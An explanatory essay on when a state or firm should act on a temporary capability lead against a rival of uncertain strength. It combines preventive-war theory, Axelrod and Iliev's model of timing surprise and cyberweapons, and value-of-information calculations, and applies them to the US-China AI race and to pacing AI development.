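# When to act on a temporary capability lead against a rival of unknown strength

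## What is a temporary lead, and what can its holder do with it?

A temporary lead is an advantage in capability that its holder expects to lose whether or not it uses it. An army may have a weapon that its enemy will soon copy, or a company may have a product that competitors will match within the year. The side that is ahead (the leader) has to choose between acting on its advantage and waiting, often without knowing how strong the other side (the rival) is. Acting means using the lead in a way that the leader cannot fully take back, such as attacking or coercing the rival, or deploying the capability. Political scientists have studied this choice mainly as a cause of war. More recently, people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have encountered it too.

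The United States was in this position with China in the autumn of 2026. American companies had the best AI models, but estimates of their lead varied. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from a group that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both figures could be right, since the first measures how long ago American models scored what Chinese models score now and the second measures the current difference in performance. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, reported for the Associated Press that China was closing the gap rapidly. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under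 threat as models may fall behind* put the lag at up to nine months and perhaps growing, because Washington had tightened its controls on chips and American companies had made their models harder to copy. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, had put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". A government that believes its lead is nearly gone will feel that it must act now, but if it believes the lead is nine months and growing, it has time to assess the situation first.

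### Acting, learning and growing

A leader can act now, wait in order to learn how strong the rival is, or wait in order to grow stronger itself.

If the leader has misjudged the rival, acting now does more harm than waiting. In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy quotes Bismarck, who compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. Levy lists what a state has to weigh before it attacks a rising power: its chance of winning, the losses it expects, how other states will respond, and the damage to the international order and to its support at home. The case for a limited strike depends largely on how fast the target can rebuild, since a delay of only a few years may not justify the risk.

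The lead shrinks while its holder gathers intelligence about the rival, and the findings may be inconclusive. The delay makes sense only if some possible finding would change the leader's decision. A government that would attack whether its rival was weak or strong gains nothing by finding out which it faces. Where the finding would matter, the burden of gathering good intelligence can be small compared with the harm of a mistaken war. This is already a policy question in AI. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommended that US intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis on AI development abroad.

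A leader that waits in order to grow stronger gains something from the delay even if it learns nothing. Levy argues that a state has less reason to attack if it has other options, such as building up arms, finding allies or reviving its economy. But building strength helps only if it slows or reverses the rival's gains, and the leader has to keep paying for it. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a state may prefer to fight if the long-run cost of arming to deter an attack is higher than the expected cost of trying to remove the threat.

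A leader can wait both to learn and to grow, but these two reasons for waiting end at different times. The case for waiting to learn ends when the information arrives or when it becomes clear that none will. The case for waiting to grow ends when further effort no longer holds the rival off. Waiting is also not safe by default. Levy calls preventive war a gamble and says the same of inaction by a state in decline. Timing models compare acting now with waiting by calculation, starting from the chance that an advantage will still work in the next period if the leader uses it now and the chance that it will if the leader does not.

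### What the leader does not know

The question "How strong is the rival?" usually combines three: what the rival can do today, how fast it is catching up, and what it would do with the strength it gains. People who argue about leads shift between them, although each requires different evidence.

In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Kyle Chan reported that China's top AI models trailed American ones by "several months or more", which puts no upper limit on the gap. He also compared budgets. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A leader can infer something from those budgets about how the gap is likely to change, but very little about how wide it is now.

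In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, finds this sort of confusion throughout the American debate. ("Pacing" means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.) Qian argues that people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. For example, some observers conclude that China will win because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But electricity is at best weak evidence of how fast China can advance, because Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and memory, and more power cannot make up for that. A government plan to lead the world in AI is evidence of intentions, and anyone who reads it as a measure of strength will underestimate the American lead. Qian's aim is to show that Americans overrate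 China, but a complacent leader could make the opposite mistake by treating a comfortable margin on today's tests as proof that the margin will last.

According to Levy, leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will eventually rise take the speed of its rise as a clue, and a fast rise also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or come to terms. Both effects of a fast rise make leaders more likely to use force. A leader that does not know how fast its lead is shrinking also cannot tell how much of that lead it would lose during another month of inquiry.

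Intentions are probably the hardest of the three to establish, and better information about them may make war more likely. In Powell's example, Britain in the 1930s was deeply unsure how much Hitler wanted. War became more likely as the British government grew more certain and concluded that he wanted more than it would ever concede. But a power may also let a rival overtake it without fighting. Levy notes that Britain did not go to war to stop the rise of the United States at the end of the nineteenth century.

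### Striking first, and why a bargain may fail

Writers on war distinguish two reasons for striking first. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects the rival to be stronger later; Israel's strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is a standard example. It makes a preemptive attack because it believes the rival is about to attack. Levy distinguishes the two by motive, saying that preemptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want one soon to avoid risking a worse one later. Preemption also depends on a judgement about what the rival intends to do very soon, while prevention depends on a forecast of the rival's strength, perhaps years ahead.

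The distinction between preemption and prevention seems worth keeping because the two claims rest on different evidence, such as troops massing on a border for the first and a ten-year projection for the second. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, is more sceptical. It grants that academics criticised the Bush administration for blurring the two terms, but replies that the academics have trouble separating them too and that much of the distinction is a moral preference. The study has a point, since "preemptive" is the more respectable word and a government with a weak case has good reason to use it.

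War is costly, so in both kinds of attack there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that private information and commitment problems are the two main reasons rational leaders fail to reach such settlements.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or intentions and the other does not. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance against Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders thought their own victory almost certain. The better-informed side may not correct the other, because a state that reveals its capabilities and plans can lose the advantage they give it, and a state that wants concessions has reason to exaggerate. If the leader demanded less whenever a rival claimed to be strong, every rival would make that claim, and the leader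 would learn nothing from it. To be believed, a rival has to do something that a weaker or less determined one might be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, and Fearon notes that such costly signals can themselves increase the risk of war. A leader that waits to learn its rival's strength therefore cannot count on the rival to shorten the wait.

A commitment problem arises when a side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself not to use that strength. Before 1914, Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back in the Balkans once its army had grown. This problem can lead to war even if neither side is hiding anything. In Fearon's account, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Powell traces both preventive and preemptive wars to a large, rapid shift in power that the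 parties cannot offset with promises.

This limits what a leader can gain by waiting to learn more. Better intelligence may settle a disagreement about who is stronger, but it doesn't make the rival's promises binding. It could also make matters worse by showing that the rival is rising faster than the leader had thought. Fearon allows one way out, which is for the rising side to give up or limit some of the sources of its new strength. It may have good reason to, since doing so may avert an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of his explanations to a race for superintelligent AI and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

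In writing about AI, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, sets the threshold at complete world domination and adds that it changes over time. A technology that would have given its owner control of the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The power to destroy may fall well short of this threshold. When only the United States had atomic bombs, it could wreck cities, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Acting with a decisive advantage could make a temporary lead permanent, while acting with anything less may leave a rival that can recover and now has a grievance.

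### Two ways to use an AI lead

In AI, a developer or government can use a temporary lead in two conflicting ways. It can exploit the lead by selling models that competitors cannot match or by using them to gain military and political power. It can also slow down and use the time to make its systems safer before the rival catches up. Slowing down gives up some of the lead, which is a loss if the goal is to exploit it but the purpose of having it if the goal is safety.

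The American AI company Anthropic has spoken of its country's lead in both ways. In a May 2026 paper, it argued that democracies must lead in AI, linked that lead to the power to shape the rules and norms for the technology, and said the present task is largely to "avoid squandering our advantage". The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) summarized the argument as saying that the United States can lock in its advantage through 2028 if it closes the loopholes in its controls now. In September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, and treated the lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can slow down. In an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he had called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", and looked for a way to slow down and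 still stay ahead. The two uses share a first step, since a country that wants to slow down later also has reason to build up its lead first.

A leader that is six and a half months ahead and pauses for three months will still be three and a half months ahead, provided that the rival keeps up its pace during the pause and the original estimate of the lead was right. The rival may slow down if it relies on copying the leader. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese developers are widely believed to have made much of their progress by distillation, which means training their models on what they extract from American ones, though several of the leading Chinese companies deny it. If the belief is right, a pause leaves the rival with less to copy, and the lead shrinks by less than three months. But if the lead was only three months to begin with, a pause in which the rival keeps up its pace uses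 up all of it.

Qian heard people in Washington say that they would be more comfortable with pacing once the United States was further ahead. When Qian asked them how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from the policies they favoured that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better", a standard that no lead can meet.

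## When should a lead that is running out be used?

Even a leader that knows its rival's exact strength must decide when to act. Its advantage may be gone by next year, but using it today may destroy it. Spies and codebreakers know this problem well, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod modeled it.

### Waiting for a better occasion

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, grouped together double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons. Each can surprise an enemy, but using it usually risks exposing it. British codebreakers read German signals in the Second World War, and any action Britain took on that intelligence might have led Germany to change its ciphers. Axelrod notes that the historian Anthony Cave Brown thought Britain had left Coventry exposed to bombing to protect the secret, and that fellow historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed this.

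Axelrod's rule is to hold the advantage back until the stakes reach a certain threshold, then use it. He illustrated this with a dice game in which the player pays to stay in while waiting for a good roll. A player who cashes in on any roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more raises the average to $8.25, but holding out for a six loses $3 on average. Axelrod proved that a threshold is the best policy in models of this kind, though not in a wider class where the present situation affects what comes next. He also assumed that the leader's decision to act does not affect the stakes, which is a large assumption between rivals.

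The rule is harder to apply during a long peace, when an advantage decays every year and much of it will be gone before the next occasion to use it. Axelrod, who credits the point to William Harris, concludes that the holder then has a reason to use it in peacetime for smaller ends, such as influencing the other side's defence investments. A possible victim can use the same reasoning to prevent surprise. Axelrod suggests that a treaty on troop withdrawals or arms control can proceed in stages, so that neither side would gain from surprise at any point.

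### The calculation

Axelrod returned to the problem in 2014 with Rumen Iliev. *Timing of cyber conflict* applied the idea to cyberweapons, many of which rely on zero-day exploits (attacks through a software flaw that the defenders do not yet know about).

In each period the attacker knows the current stakes, s, but only the probability of each level of future stakes. It chooses a threshold, T, and uses the weapon whenever s is at least T, which brings it an average gain of G(T). Persistence, P, is the probability that the weapon will still work in the next period if the attacker holds it back now. Stealth, S, is the same probability if the attacker uses it now. The discount factor, w, accounts for later gains being worth less. At w = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.

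Let V be the value of having the weapon. An attacker that uses it gets G(T) at once and keeps a weapon worth wSV. An attacker that holds back gets nothing now and keeps a weapon worth wPV. Weighting the two by how often each happens gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

and solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

In Axelrod and Iliev's worked example, the roll of a die sets the stakes, w is 0.9, and using the weapon halves its chance of survival, so S = P/2. With a persistence of 0.8 and a threshold of 3, four of the six possible rolls reach the threshold, and they average 4.5, so the numerator is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the weapon is worth 3/0.52, or 5.77. Axelrod and Iliev repeat this calculation for every threshold and for ten levels of persistence, three of which appear below.

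| Use the weapon on a roll of | P = 0.1 | P = 0.8 | P = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | **3.66** | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 or more | 3.52 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 or more | 3.19 | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 4 or more | 2.68 | 5.43 | **7.69** |
| 5 or more | 1.98 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

At a persistence of 0.1, the attacker should use the weapon at once, whatever the stakes, because it will probably be useless next year. At 0.8, the attacker should wait until the stakes reach 3, and at 1.0, until they reach 4.

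The same equation gives a simpler rule. Using the weapon gains s now but lowers its chance of survival from P to S, so the attacker should use it when s is greater than w(P − S)V, the expected loss of future value. At a persistence of 0.8 that loss is 2.08, so a roll of 2 is just too low and a 3 is enough.

Persistence and stealth both make the weapon more valuable, but they move the threshold in opposite directions. Higher persistence raises it because the attacker has more to lose by using the weapon. Higher stealth lowers it because the weapon is more likely to remain usable afterward, so the attacker loses less by using it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 when stealth is 0.1, 2 when stealth is 0.5, and 1 when stealth is 0.7.

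How long to wait also depends on how much the stakes vary. If they never change, as for a criminal selling stolen card numbers, waiting gains nothing. In international affairs a few events matter far more than all the others, which Axelrod and Iliev represent by changing the payoffs on the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With these payoffs and a persistence of 0.8, the attacker should wait for at least the fourth face instead of the third.

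The table also shows how much value an attacker loses by choosing the wrong threshold. At a persistence of 0.8, an attacker that never waits gets about 95 percent of the best possible value, while one that insists on a six gets about half. Never waiting loses more when the weapon is sure to last, but even then it is better than holding out for a six. In this example, at least, a leader that is unsure where to set its threshold should worry more about setting it too high than too low.

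### Stuxnet, Saudi Aramco and rare earths

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It depended on four separate zero-day exploits, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers made it stealthy by having it speed up centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them, and by keeping the control panel from showing the change. Nobody detected it for 17 months. The stakes were also high, because delaying Iran's enrichment was worth much more before Iran could build a weapon than afterwards. All three factors favour early use, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that Stuxnet was apparently used early. They estimate that it delayed Iran's programme by only about six months.

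The attack on Saudi Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is harder to explain. Soon after Stuxnet came to light, Iran launched malware that spread to 30,000 of the company's workstations. The company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. A weapon with so little stealth is normally worth saving. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the haste to the stakes, since Iran's leaders presumably felt they had to show audiences at home and abroad that they were not passive.

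That explanation may be right, but the only evidence for the high stakes is that Iran attacked. The third case has the same weakness. China's army spied on American companies year after year when the stakes were not especially high, and Axelrod and Iliev suggest that it may have expected its tools to stop working soon even if unused (low persistence) or to escape notice when used (high stealth). If an analyst can choose the stakes, persistence and stealth after the event, almost any date of attack will look rational. The cases therefore illustrate how to use these terms but are weak evidence that governments reason this way.

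Axelrod and Iliev judge that China, the holder in the fourth case, made a mistake. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars, and it abruptly stopped selling them. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. The advantage had been very persistent, because other countries had been happy to close their own mines and buy cheaply from China, but it had almost no stealth. According to Axelrod and Iliev, China should have saved it for something more important than a trawler captain. But they were too confident that China could not coerce others this way again. China restricted rare-earth exports during a trade dispute with the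 United States in 2025, and the restrictions still did harm, which suggests that a rival may take a very long time to fix a weakness it knows about.

A lead's persistence also depends on how hard other people are working. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people hunt for software flaws, someone else is more likely to find any given flaw and sell it to the target. This reduces persistence and lowers the best threshold, so owners use their weapons sooner. A rival that speeds up its own research may therefore prompt the leader to attack sooner.

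### Can anyone measure the stakes?

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin, two researchers at Penn State, call the model impractical. They accept that there is enough history to estimate persistence and stealth, but think the stakes are too poorly defined to be of any use. In a polarised government every situation looks high-stakes, so nobody can measure a threshold of stakes. They add that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's, and that the model leaves out losses, such as the diplomatic damage to the United States after Germany learned of the alleged bugging of Chancellor Merkel's phone.

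The objection about losses is fair but easy to address. Axelrod and Iliev themselves say that the gains from Stuxnet should have been weighed against the harm done by its escape, which broke a precedent against industrial sabotage. The objection about measurement is more serious, and it still partly applies to Paulson and Griffin's approach. They replace the stakes with a gain and a loss for each date, which are also hard to measure, and suggest asking decision-makers for consensus estimates.

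In this version of the model, if gains and losses are constant or shrink at a fixed rate, the best policy is either to use the weapon now or never to use it. The value of attacking can dip at some date in between, but it cannot peak there. So a leader whose position can only get worse has no reason to wait for a later date. Waiting makes sense only if something may improve, such as the stakes or the leader's own strength.

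Their results are harder to trust when gains drift up and down at random. They simulated 10,000 random paths and picked the best date on each one after seeing the whole path, which no government can do. Their two versions also disagree about how large a gain Iran had to expect to be right to attack Aramco immediately, with a threshold of 5.7 (in their units) in one and 11.3 in the other. For Stuxnet, they set persistence at 0.2 and stealth at 0.8, which makes the worm more likely to survive if its owners used it than if they did not, although Axelrod and Iliev define stealth as the lower of the two. With those inputs, using the weapon now increases its expected value later, so immediate use is bound to come out best.

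### When waiting makes the leader stronger, or weaker

Persistence is constant in Axelrod and Iliev's model, so a weapon that has survived ten years is as likely to survive the eleventh as a new one is to survive its first. A temporary lead is different because its holder can expect it to end. Suppose that an advantage works only once, is certain to last for exactly six rolls of the die, and w is again 0.9. The holder should use it only on a 5 or 6 in the first two rolls, on a 4 or higher in the next three, and on any number in the last. A leader whose advantage is running out can therefore rationally start a fight over something it would have ignored a few years earlier.

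The leader's strength may also change while it waits. A common simplification sets each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total strength. In another purely illustrative example, a leader with a strength of 60 faces a rival with 40, so the leader's chance of winning is 0.60. If the leader grows by 10 percent in each period and the rival by 25 percent, the leader's chance falls to 0.57 after one period and 0.54 after two. The two sides are almost level after three periods, and the rival is ahead after four.

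Changes in the leader's chance of winning depend on how fast each side grows in proportion to its size. If the rival grew by only 12 percent, the leader would add 6 in the first period and the rival 4.8. The gap between them would widen from 20 to 21.2, but the leader's chance of winning would still fall slightly. A government that watches the absolute gap could therefore believe its position is improving while its chance of winning falls.

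How fast the odds fall depends on how much a small advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. If that chance depends on the squares of the two strengths, the leader in the first example starts at 0.69 and drops to 0.57 in two periods, twice the loss in the original version. These figures only compare fighting now with fighting later. A leader whose chances are falling may still do better by not fighting at all, especially if it can reach a bargain.

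The leader may also have to wait because its attack is not ready. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, models this with a game that resembles chess with a clock. Both players prepare during every turn, but only the player whose turn it is loses time on the clock. The first player needs enough preparation to attack, and the second needs enough to defend. The first player gains from attacking only if the attack is ready, the defence is not, and the clock has not run out.

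In Seven's example, the attacker needs four units of preparation and completes two per period, so the attack is ready at date 2. The defence also needs four units. The defender completes one in each period while the attacker thinks and one more on its own turn, so it can defend against any attack made at date 3 or later. The attack can therefore succeed only at date 2. If the defender completed two units per period, its defence would also be ready at date 2, and attacking would never be worthwhile.

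This model gives a leader a reason to wait that doesn't depend on the stakes, but it also sets a firm limit on how long to wait. *Malware Epidemics Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* (2018) describes a similar window in a mathematical model of a battle that combines malware with conventional weapons. The attacker does best when infections peak during the battle. Releasing the malware too early gives the enemy time to patch its systems before the fighting starts, and releasing it too late leaves too few of them infected to matter.

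Seven's result depends on the strong assumption that both players can always see each other's preparation. Seven says that the method of solving the game would generally fail if preparation were private. The model also fixes in advance how fast the defender prepares against a given attack, whereas a real rival that saw an attack coming would put more effort into stopping it. In *When to Deceive*, Yang and Zhu (2025) model a defender that adapts. It has deceptions that cost money and may become less effective over time, and it chooses when to use each one while updating its beliefs about how the attacker is responding. A leader that assumes its rival won't adapt will tend to overestimate how long it has to act.

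### Showing the capability instead of using it

A leader can also reveal its capability and hope that the rival backs down. This uses part of the advantage, because the rival learns that the capability exists and can begin to copy it or defend against it, though the rival has not yet seen it work in actual use.

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology* is a December 2024 study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It uses a formal model of a crisis between two states to identify three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense. A state that is much stronger than its rival realises can reveal a weapon instead of making a military threat. A state that faces an equally strong but reckless rival can reveal one to make that rival reconsider. And a state that has performed badly in some other war can reveal one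 to restore its reputation. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu therefore expect more such displays from Russia after its losses in Ukraine.

Their first two conditions are difficult to apply together. A state should reveal its capability when it is far ahead. That reason doesn't apply when the two sides are about equal, but the state should still reveal its capability if the rival is taking irrational risks. The decision depends on the rival's beliefs and its appetite for risk, and Jensen and colleagues admit that judging these would take extensive intelligence about the rival's leaders. The rival also has to notice the display and draw the intended conclusion from it.

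Axelrod, as they read him, saw little use in revealing new capabilities in peacetime, because their value lies in their effect in war. They contrast him with Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, who argued that a state has more reason to reveal a capability when the rival would find it hard to counter and when the capability is less unique. Both views are compatible with Axelrod and Iliev's calculation. Revealing a weapon, like using it, lowers its chance of surviving to the next period, so the leader should reveal it only if the expected concession is worth more than that loss. The loss is small if the rival can do little about the weapon even after learning of it, or if the weapon would soon have been obsolete anyway. A leader whose advantage is running out therefore has less to lose by showing it. But the threat will expire along with the advantage, and a rival that knows this can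 stall until then.

The usual argument for concealing a capability is that it delays the rival's response. Disclosure, however, can lead the rival to waste money. *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken's 2020 report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, examines how the United States disclosed programmes such as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft, and notes that partial disclosure can provoke competitors into paying for defences against a capability they only half understand.

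Companies face a version of the same choice. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) model firms that make a breakthrough partway through a race and must decide whether to disclose it. Very large rewards for winning can discourage disclosure, which slows innovation overall. But secrecy does not always protect a firm. A study reported by Purdue University in 2026 found that firms that rely more on trade secrets provoke more reverse engineering, because competitors cannot learn about their products from patents or publications.

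## How long is it worth waiting to learn the rival's strength?

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the attacker always knows what it would gain by using its weapon today. A leader that does not know its rival's strength cannot know this, because it might attack a weak rival and win or attack a strong one and lose badly. If it waits, it may learn the rival's strength, but its lead may end first.

### What one report is worth

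The numbers in this example are invented. Acting gains the leader 100 if the rival is weak and loses it 150 if the rival is strong. Not acting gives 0. In the next period the leader will receive an intelligence report that is right 80 percent of the time. The lead survives until then with probability P, its persistence.

Suppose the leader puts the chance that the rival is weak at 0.7, and that acting gains 100 against a weak rival and loses 150 against a strong one. Acting now is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. The leader could instead wait for a report that is correct 80% of the time, and act only if it says the rival is weak. The chance of a correct report of weakness is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the chance of a false one is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the lead survives the wait, this plan is worth 0.56 × 100 − 0.06 × 150 = 47. If the lead survives with probability P, and is worth nothing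 once lost, waiting is worth 47P. Waiting is therefore better than acting now when P is above 25/47, or about 0.53.

The value of information is how much better the leader expects to do by deciding after a signal rather than before it. Here it is 47 − 25 = 22, before allowing for the risk that the lead will expire. The leader loses 14 by sometimes mistaking a weak rival for a strong one and holding back, but gains 36 by avoiding most of the attacks that would have failed.

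| Chance that the rival is weak | Acting now | Waiting for the report | Waiting is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −100 | 0 | The leader should not act in either case |
| 0.5 | −25 | 25P | P is above 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 36P | P is above 0 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 47P | P is above 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 58P | P is above 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 75P | Never |

If the initial chance that the rival is weak is 0.9, the report would not change the leader's choice. Even a report of strength would lower that chance only to 0.69, still above the 0.6 at which acting breaks even, so waiting would risk the lead for no gain. At 0.2 the report would not change the choice either, because a report of weakness would raise the chance only to 0.5. At 0.5 the leader should wait however fragile its lead is, because acting without the report loses 25 on average and the leader has nothing to lose by waiting.

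Waiting to learn the rival's strength is worthwhile only in a middle range of belief, or when acting without knowing it is already a bad choice. In this example, the report can change the decision only if the leader's belief is between about 0.27 and 0.86. It is most valuable at 0.6, where the leader is indifferent between the two choices.

The calculation takes the leader's belief as given, which is a weakness. A government that feels 90 percent sure when its evidence supports only 70 percent will dismiss a report it should wait for. Overconfidence therefore makes a bad attack look good and further inquiry look pointless, even when that inquiry might have stopped the attack.

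The value of waiting also depends on how accurate the report is. At a belief of 0.7, a perfect report would be worth waiting for whenever P is above 0.36, but a report that is right 60 percent of the time would be worth nothing, because the leader would do slightly better by attacking even after a report that the rival is strong.

### Uncertainty does not have to lower the odds

Uncertainty about a rival's strength can slightly raise a leader's chance of winning, so the assumption that it lowers that chance does not justify waiting. Assuming again that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, a leader with 60 has a 0.60 chance against a rival with 40. If the rival is instead equally likely to have 20 or 60, its average strength is still 40, but the leader's chance is 0.75 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, for an average of 0.625.

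Uncertainty about the rival's strength has a small effect on the leader's chance of winning, and that effect depends on the rule that turns strengths into odds. If the odds equal the ratio of the squares of the two strengths, a leader with strength 60 has a 0.90 chance against a rival with strength 20, but an average chance of about 0.89 against a rival equally likely to have strength 10 or 30.

Uncertainty matters more because the rival may turn out to be too strong to be worth attacking. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing is worth -150. Under the first rule, attacking a rival known to have a strength of 40 is worth 0. Attacking without knowing whether the rival's strength is 20 or 60 is worth 6.25 on average. A leader that could find out first would attack only the weaker rival, which raises the average to 18.75. Of that 18.75, 12.5 comes from learning the rival's strength and holding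 back if it is 60.

### Waiting for more than one report

A leader that has received one report can often wait for another. Suppose the leader in the example starts with a belief of 0.7 that its rival is weak. If the first report indicates weakness, that belief rises to 0.90. The leader should then act, because a second report of the same quality would not change its decision. If the first report indicates strength, the belief falls to 0.37 and the leader should wait again, because a second report that indicates weakness would return the belief to 0.7, where acting is worthwhile.

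The option to wait for a second report raises the value of waiting from 47P to 47P + 4P². That lowers the persistence needed to justify waiting only from 0.53 to 0.51, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first report. This small gain assumes that errors in the two reports are independent, and if both reports rely on the same spy, the second may add nothing.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied this kind of problem in the 1940s as sequential testing, in which the decision-maker chooses after each observation whether to stop or collect another. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) summarises the rule for someone deciding alone. If gathering information takes little enough effort, the decision-maker keeps learning while its belief lies between a lower and an upper cutoff. It takes the risky action once its belief reaches the upper cutoff and the safe action once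 it falls to the lower one. How long it has already waited makes no difference, because it can't recover past effort and its current belief reflects everything it has learned.

A leader should decide how strong the evidence must be before it acts, rather than how many months to wait. That standard may change during a temporary lead, because the lead's persistence, P, may fall as it ages, and the upper cutoff falls with it. With one report still to come, the leader should act at any belief above 0.81 when P is 0.9, above 0.69 when P is 0.5, and above 0.63 when P is 0.2. A leader can therefore rationally act late in a lead on evidence that would have been too weak earlier. This result is uncomfortable because a government that simply wants to attack could make the same argument.

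Economists reach a similar conclusion about investments that a firm cannot undo. In the "real options" approach, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in a 1994 book, the ability to delay is like a financial option that the firm uses up by investing. The firm should therefore invest only when the project's value exceeds its cost by enough to make up for losing that option. The leader in the example is in the same position at a belief of 0.65. Acting would gain 12.5 on average, but waiting is better as long as P is above 0.30.

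People tend to demand too small a premium at first. In *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007), Oprea, Friedman and Anderson had 69 people play 80 rounds each of a game in which the value of an investment drifted upward at random and the opportunity could expire at any moment. The best policy was to invest when the value first reached (1 + w) times the cost, where the premium w depended on the drift, the volatility and the risk of expiry. In the published version, *Learning to wait* (2009), players invested at close to the right value when the premium was low. When it was higher, they invested too early at first, but by the last 20 rounds they had come close to the best policy. They had played 60 rounds by then, and a government deciding whether to start a war does not get that practice.

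### A rival that may move first

Now suppose that the rival may act first if the leader waits, and that the leader can remove this danger by acting at once. With a belief of 0.7 and a persistence of 0.9, waiting would be worth 42.3 if the rival did nothing, compared with 25 for acting now. If the rival's move would only close off the leader's opportunity, the leader should wait if the chance of that move is below 41 percent. If the move would also cause the leader a loss of 100, the limit drops to 12 percent.

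Fear that the rival will act first can also push a leader, like Levy's preemptor, into a bet it expects to lose. At a belief of 0.5, acting loses 25 on average, and waiting was the right choice at any persistence as long as the rival did not act. But if the chance that the rival will inflict a loss of 100 is above 39 percent, acting has the smaller expected loss.

The chance that the rival will move first depends partly on what the rival expects the leader to do. Economists study this in preemption games, in which each player chooses when to act and the first to act has an advantage. According to *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that competition to move first can eliminate the whole advantage of doing so, leaving both players with what the second mover would expect. In Steg and Thijssen's own model, a firm that foresees a damaging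 race may act before it starts, while conditions still favour the firm, because it expects to do worse once both firms are trying to move first.

In some rivalries the second mover does better, for instance because the first bears the expense of opening a market, so each side waits for the other. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) describes a game in which players gain by waiting and only the last to move suffers a penalty. Players therefore tend to delay until the threat of that penalty outweighs the gain from waiting. A leader should work out what it would lose by moving second before it lets the fear of being second cut its inquiries short.

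### When both sides are learning

Bai combines Wald's problem with a race. Two companies are developing a self-driving car and do not know whether the technology will work. Each can pay for research that may show conclusively that it works or that it doesn't, and each grows slightly more optimistic while its research shows neither. The first to start mass production does better than the second, whether or not the technology works. Neither company can see what the other has found or whether it has already started production.

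If both companies are very pessimistic, they give up without doing any research. If they are less pessimistic, they do research for a while and then start production at a random moment. The moment is random because if one company always stopped research at the same point, the other would start production just before it. If they are optimistic enough, they start production at once.

In this model, waiting to learn more means risking that the rival moves first, as well as paying for research. That risk remains even when research is free. With free research, a company without a rival would keep learning until it was certain, but a company with one may act immediately on what it already believes. A government could therefore give its intelligence agencies an unlimited budget and still be right not to wait for their findings.

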